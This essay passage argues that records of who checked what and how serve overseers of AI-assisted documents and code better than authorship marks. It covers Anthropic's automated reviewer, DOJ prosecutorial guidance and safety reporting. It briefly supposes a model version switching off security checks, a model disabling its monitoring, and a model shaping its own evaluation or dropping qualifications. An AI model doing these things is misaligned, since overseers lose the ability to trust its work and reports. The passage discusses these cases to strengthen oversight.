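For someone looking for errors, the difference between 80% and 90% hardly matters. Marks could improve the search by a factor of at most 1.25 at 80% and 1.11 at 90%, and the actual improvement is probably smaller. According to Anthropic, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but roughly as good by June. They were judging quality in general, including how easily another engineer can build on the code, not counting errors. If error rates are roughly equal too, knowing which lines are Claude's doesn't help a reviewer choose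 where to look.

Reviewers increasingly need that help. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company expects human review to slow AI development if people can't keep pace. In response, it uses an automated Claude reviewer to check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge, regardless of who or what wrote it. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

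Finding a third is useful, but someone else still has to find the other two-thirds. A model checking code from a similar model may also share its blind spots, so a record that a change "passed review" should include who or what reviewed it. People can then spend their time on changes where a mistake would do the most damage, such as code that controls who can read customers' data.

More detailed marks could still help after a failure. Suppose AI wrote 90% of a program's code, and engineers discover that one model version, which wrote 5% of the code, tended to switch off a security check. If the marks read only "AI", the engineers would have to search the whole 90%, but if the marks included the version, they could search just the 5%. Cursor's format for marking code has a field for the model's name. Ordinary writing software and disclosure forms rarely connect a passage to a particular model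 version, so a company that found a similar fault in its reports would have more trouble tracing it.

### What American prosecutors will ask companies to reconstruct

On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that prosecutors will use to evaluate compliance programmes, company controls meant to prevent and detect crimes, at firms that develop, deploy or use AI. Attorney General Todd Blanche's memorandum calls the technology "Super Intelligence", the American government's new official term. But Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, explains that the underlying legal definition is broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools. That definition would probably also cover the model that drafted the leakage report.

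Blanche directs prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI did and of what people did around it, including their instructions, decisions and any warnings. Robinson gives the example of an agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight while no employee touches a key. Investigators would already know that a machine wrote the email, so marking it as machine-written would not help them. They would need to find out what the company had allowed the agent to do and who was supposed to be watching it.

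The same applies to an ordinary document. Suppose prosecutors suspect that an American water company used its leakage report to hide the worst leaks. Perfect line-by-line marks would show them who worded each surviving sentence. But the analyst cut one of the model's sections, so they would also want to know what it said, why she cut it, whether anyone had warned her not to, and whether someone had told the model to play down the figures, and the final report might contain no trace of any of this.

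These events matter to prosecutors under criminal law. Under the guidance, using AI doesn't change the elements of an offence. A system's unexpected behaviour doesn't create criminal liability by itself, and handing a task to AI doesn't protect the company or its staff. Many offences depend on what a person knew or intended, and a warning that a manager ignored is usually better evidence of that than who wrote a sentence.

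According to Robinson, prosecutors might also ask whether people independent of the work can rebuild an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve the evidence once an investigation starts. The guidance adds to questions that the department published in 2024, some of which the law firm Haynes Boone reproduces. One was "What baseline of human decision-making is used to assess AI?" and another was how a company monitors and enforces accountability for using AI. A company could answer both of these without attributing any passage to a person or an AI.

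The guidance doesn't require a full log. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes the memo's statement that it creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular "recordkeeping procedure". Companies can therefore choose how to keep records, but they have no precise standard for a "reliable account". Most documents will never come before a prosecutor anyway.

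Companies can still benefit from good records. Prosecutors may give a company credit for a sensible compliance programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct, and early detection that leads the company to fix and report a problem can count strongly in its favour. But a list of what the AI had permission to do won't be enough, because, as Smalley reports, technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" don't by themselves establish that controls are effective.

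Confidentiality makes this harder. In August, OpenAI said it would offer eligible business customers "zero data retention" for its most advanced models (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System*). This means that, with some exceptions, the provider doesn't store prompts and replies after processing them. OpenAI aimed the offer at organisations that handle sensitive material such as health and financial records.

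Under Blanche's memo, prosecutors should examine whether a company's choice of zero data retention was reasonable, including whether the company kept other evidence. A hospital could reasonably refuse to leave patients' details on OpenAI's computers but keep its own protected record of what staff asked the model to do and which replies they used, perhaps with the patients' names removed. That would cost money and create another store of sensitive information to guard. But if neither the provider nor the hospital keeps a record, investigators may have only the finished documents and people's memories.

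### Who writes the documents that overseers of AI rely on?

The stakes are higher when the document is about an AI system's own safety. Suppose a developer's report to a regulator contains this sentence: "The model did not try to disable its monitoring in any of 400 tests." A person may have typed every word, but it would matter more to the regulator whether a person or a model designed the tests, who or what graded them, whether anyone read the transcripts, and who approved the claim.

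Anthropic's June report answers some questions of this kind. One graph shows how often Claude completes coding tasks, and the note below it discloses that another Claude judged the sessions. In a separate test, the company picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and had models propose a next step. A Claude that could see how each session turned out then judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April, the model's step was judged better 64% of the time.

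These disclosures help an overseer more than knowing who worded the graph's title. A reader who learns that Claude graded Claude can ask whether people regraded a sample and how often they agreed with Claude. The report also warns that the 129 moments weren't a fair comparison, because Anthropic chose them knowing that the human decision had room for improvement.

Another of its examples shows how much span-level marking could miss. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. If a person had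 written up this work without AI help, a marked copy would show no AI text, although AI had done nearly all of the research.

Developers disclose some AI involvement in other documents that outsiders rely on. For example, TechSpot reports that Rao said Claude produces financial statements at Anthropic. Public information about who drafts developers' safety reports is harder to find, and figures on how much code AI writes are no substitute for it.

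Phrasing can still matter in a safety report. If a model shortens "in any of the 400 tests that we could score" to "in any of 400 tests", the regulator loses the important qualification that some tests may not have been scored. Marking the sentence wouldn't reveal the omission, so someone has to compare the final claim with the test results.

A developer should also disclose if a model helped write its own evaluation. Even if every sentence is accurate, the model may have influenced which results were included and how much attention they received. A document-level statement is enough to alert the regulator to this conflict of interest. Marking spans would add little because the most likely problem is an omission. Someone should then choose the results and compare them with the raw data without using that model.

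Policy drafts have the same problem with omissions. Suppose an official asks a model for three ways to regulate AI companies, rejects two and writes up the third in her own words. The draft contains no AI text, and only the conversation would show the rejected options and the model's reasons for ranking them, which could matter to a legislator reviewing the decision.

In August, the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) issued *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), on deciding when prompts, outputs, audit trails and other AI materials are federal records. Agencies may dispose of these records only under a schedule NARA has approved. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions in effect protect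 their decisions from oversight, though they consider prompts to be records only in narrow circumstances. Keeping every request to fix a comma would make the important exchanges hard to find, but an official who alone decides which exchanges are important can leave out embarrassing ones.

### Where marked spans work well

Some text in a safety report does need marking. If the report quotes a model's answer to a dangerous question, readers have to know that these are the model's exact words, because the answer is evidence about the model. An editor who tidies its grammar or removes a hesitation damages that evidence. The same is true of an error message from a test, or a summary that a developer includes to show how well its model summarises.

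Marking these passages takes little effort. The author puts a border around the text, names the model and its version, and leaves the wording unchanged. If she shortens the passage, she can show the cut as she would in any quotation and keep the original in an appendix or a log. An overseer with access to the log can compare it with the marked passage and determine whether the mark is accurate, which isn't possible for a paragraph that several people and models have reworked under an unstated attribution rule.

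The appendix to the leakage report also qualifies, as long as nobody edits it. The mark would help the secretary send the appendix to an engineer with a clear request to check a model's unedited work. Once the engineer began rewriting, the mark would have to be removed or changed.

### What a record of checking would look like

For the co-edited pages, the board could ask the analyst for a verification record instead. It might begin like this.

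| Claim in the leakage report | Evidence | Who checked it, and how | Version checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage rose by 8% last year | Meter readings | A data engineer recalculated it | Final |
| Most of the rise came from pipes laid before 1960 | Repair records | The analyst compared 40 of 212 repairs | Third draft |
| New valves would cut leakage by a fifth | An estimate from the model | Nobody | None |

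The board can now see that nobody has checked an estimate it might spend money on. The estimate would need checking just as much if a person had made it. The entry mentions the model because the estimate has no other source, which the board should know.

The second row has a different weakness. The analyst checked the third draft, but the model tightened the prose afterwards and could have changed "many" to "most". A verification record therefore has to name the version somebody checked. If a later edit changes the claim's wording, someone has to check it against the evidence again. Software can flag changed sentences without determining who owns them.

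Even the first row can be misread. The engineer may have confirmed that the volume of lost water rose by 8%, but a reader could take "leakage" to mean the number of leaks. Tian and Narayanan describe a similar problem in mathematics. A proof assistant can verify a formal statement completely, but somebody still has to confirm that it means the same as the theorem in the paper. They expect research publications to develop two layers, a detailed machine-readable record and an explanation for people, and consider keeping the two in agreement an important challenge.

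They also point out that readers of traditional papers presume the authors have checked everything, but aren't told which steps they checked or how. That presumption was reasonable when someone had to work through an argument to write it down. It is much weaker when a model can produce six fluent pages that nobody has worked through.

A record of which pages have been checked can help the next checker choose where to look, even when authorship marks can't. Suppose a model wrote all 100 pages of a document, with one error on every second page. A colleague has checked 60 pages and corrected four in five of their errors, leaving six on those pages. The 40 unchecked pages still have 20. Someone with time for ten more pages would find about 2.6 errors by choosing pages at random, but five by choosing unchecked ones. Authorship marks wouldn't improve on the random choice, because every page would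 be marked as AI-written.

This only works if the record is accurate. If the colleague signed off the 60 pages without checking them, the next checker would skip them for no good reason. A bare certification has the same weakness, since a busy manager can sign one without opening the document. A verification record is easier to test because it lists the evidence and the method. The secretary can pick five entries, ask another engineer to repeat the checks, and distrust the rest if two fail.

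The main objection to checking and recording every claim is the time it takes. If the leakage report makes 60 factual claims and each takes ten minutes to check and record, the analyst needs ten hours, possibly more than she spent producing the report. She could save time by checking only the claims that would change the board's decision if they were wrong, and recording the others as unchecked. Marking spans could take less time, but only if her software had kept accurate labels. Otherwise she would have to reconstruct the history of every sentence, and the board still wouldn't know whether the valve estimate was sound.

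A list of the report's claims omits any in the section the analyst cut, which is a large gap. If that section described the company's worst leaks, the report could mislead the board even if every remaining sentence passed its check. The record therefore needs to list any significant material left out, who decided to leave it out, and why.
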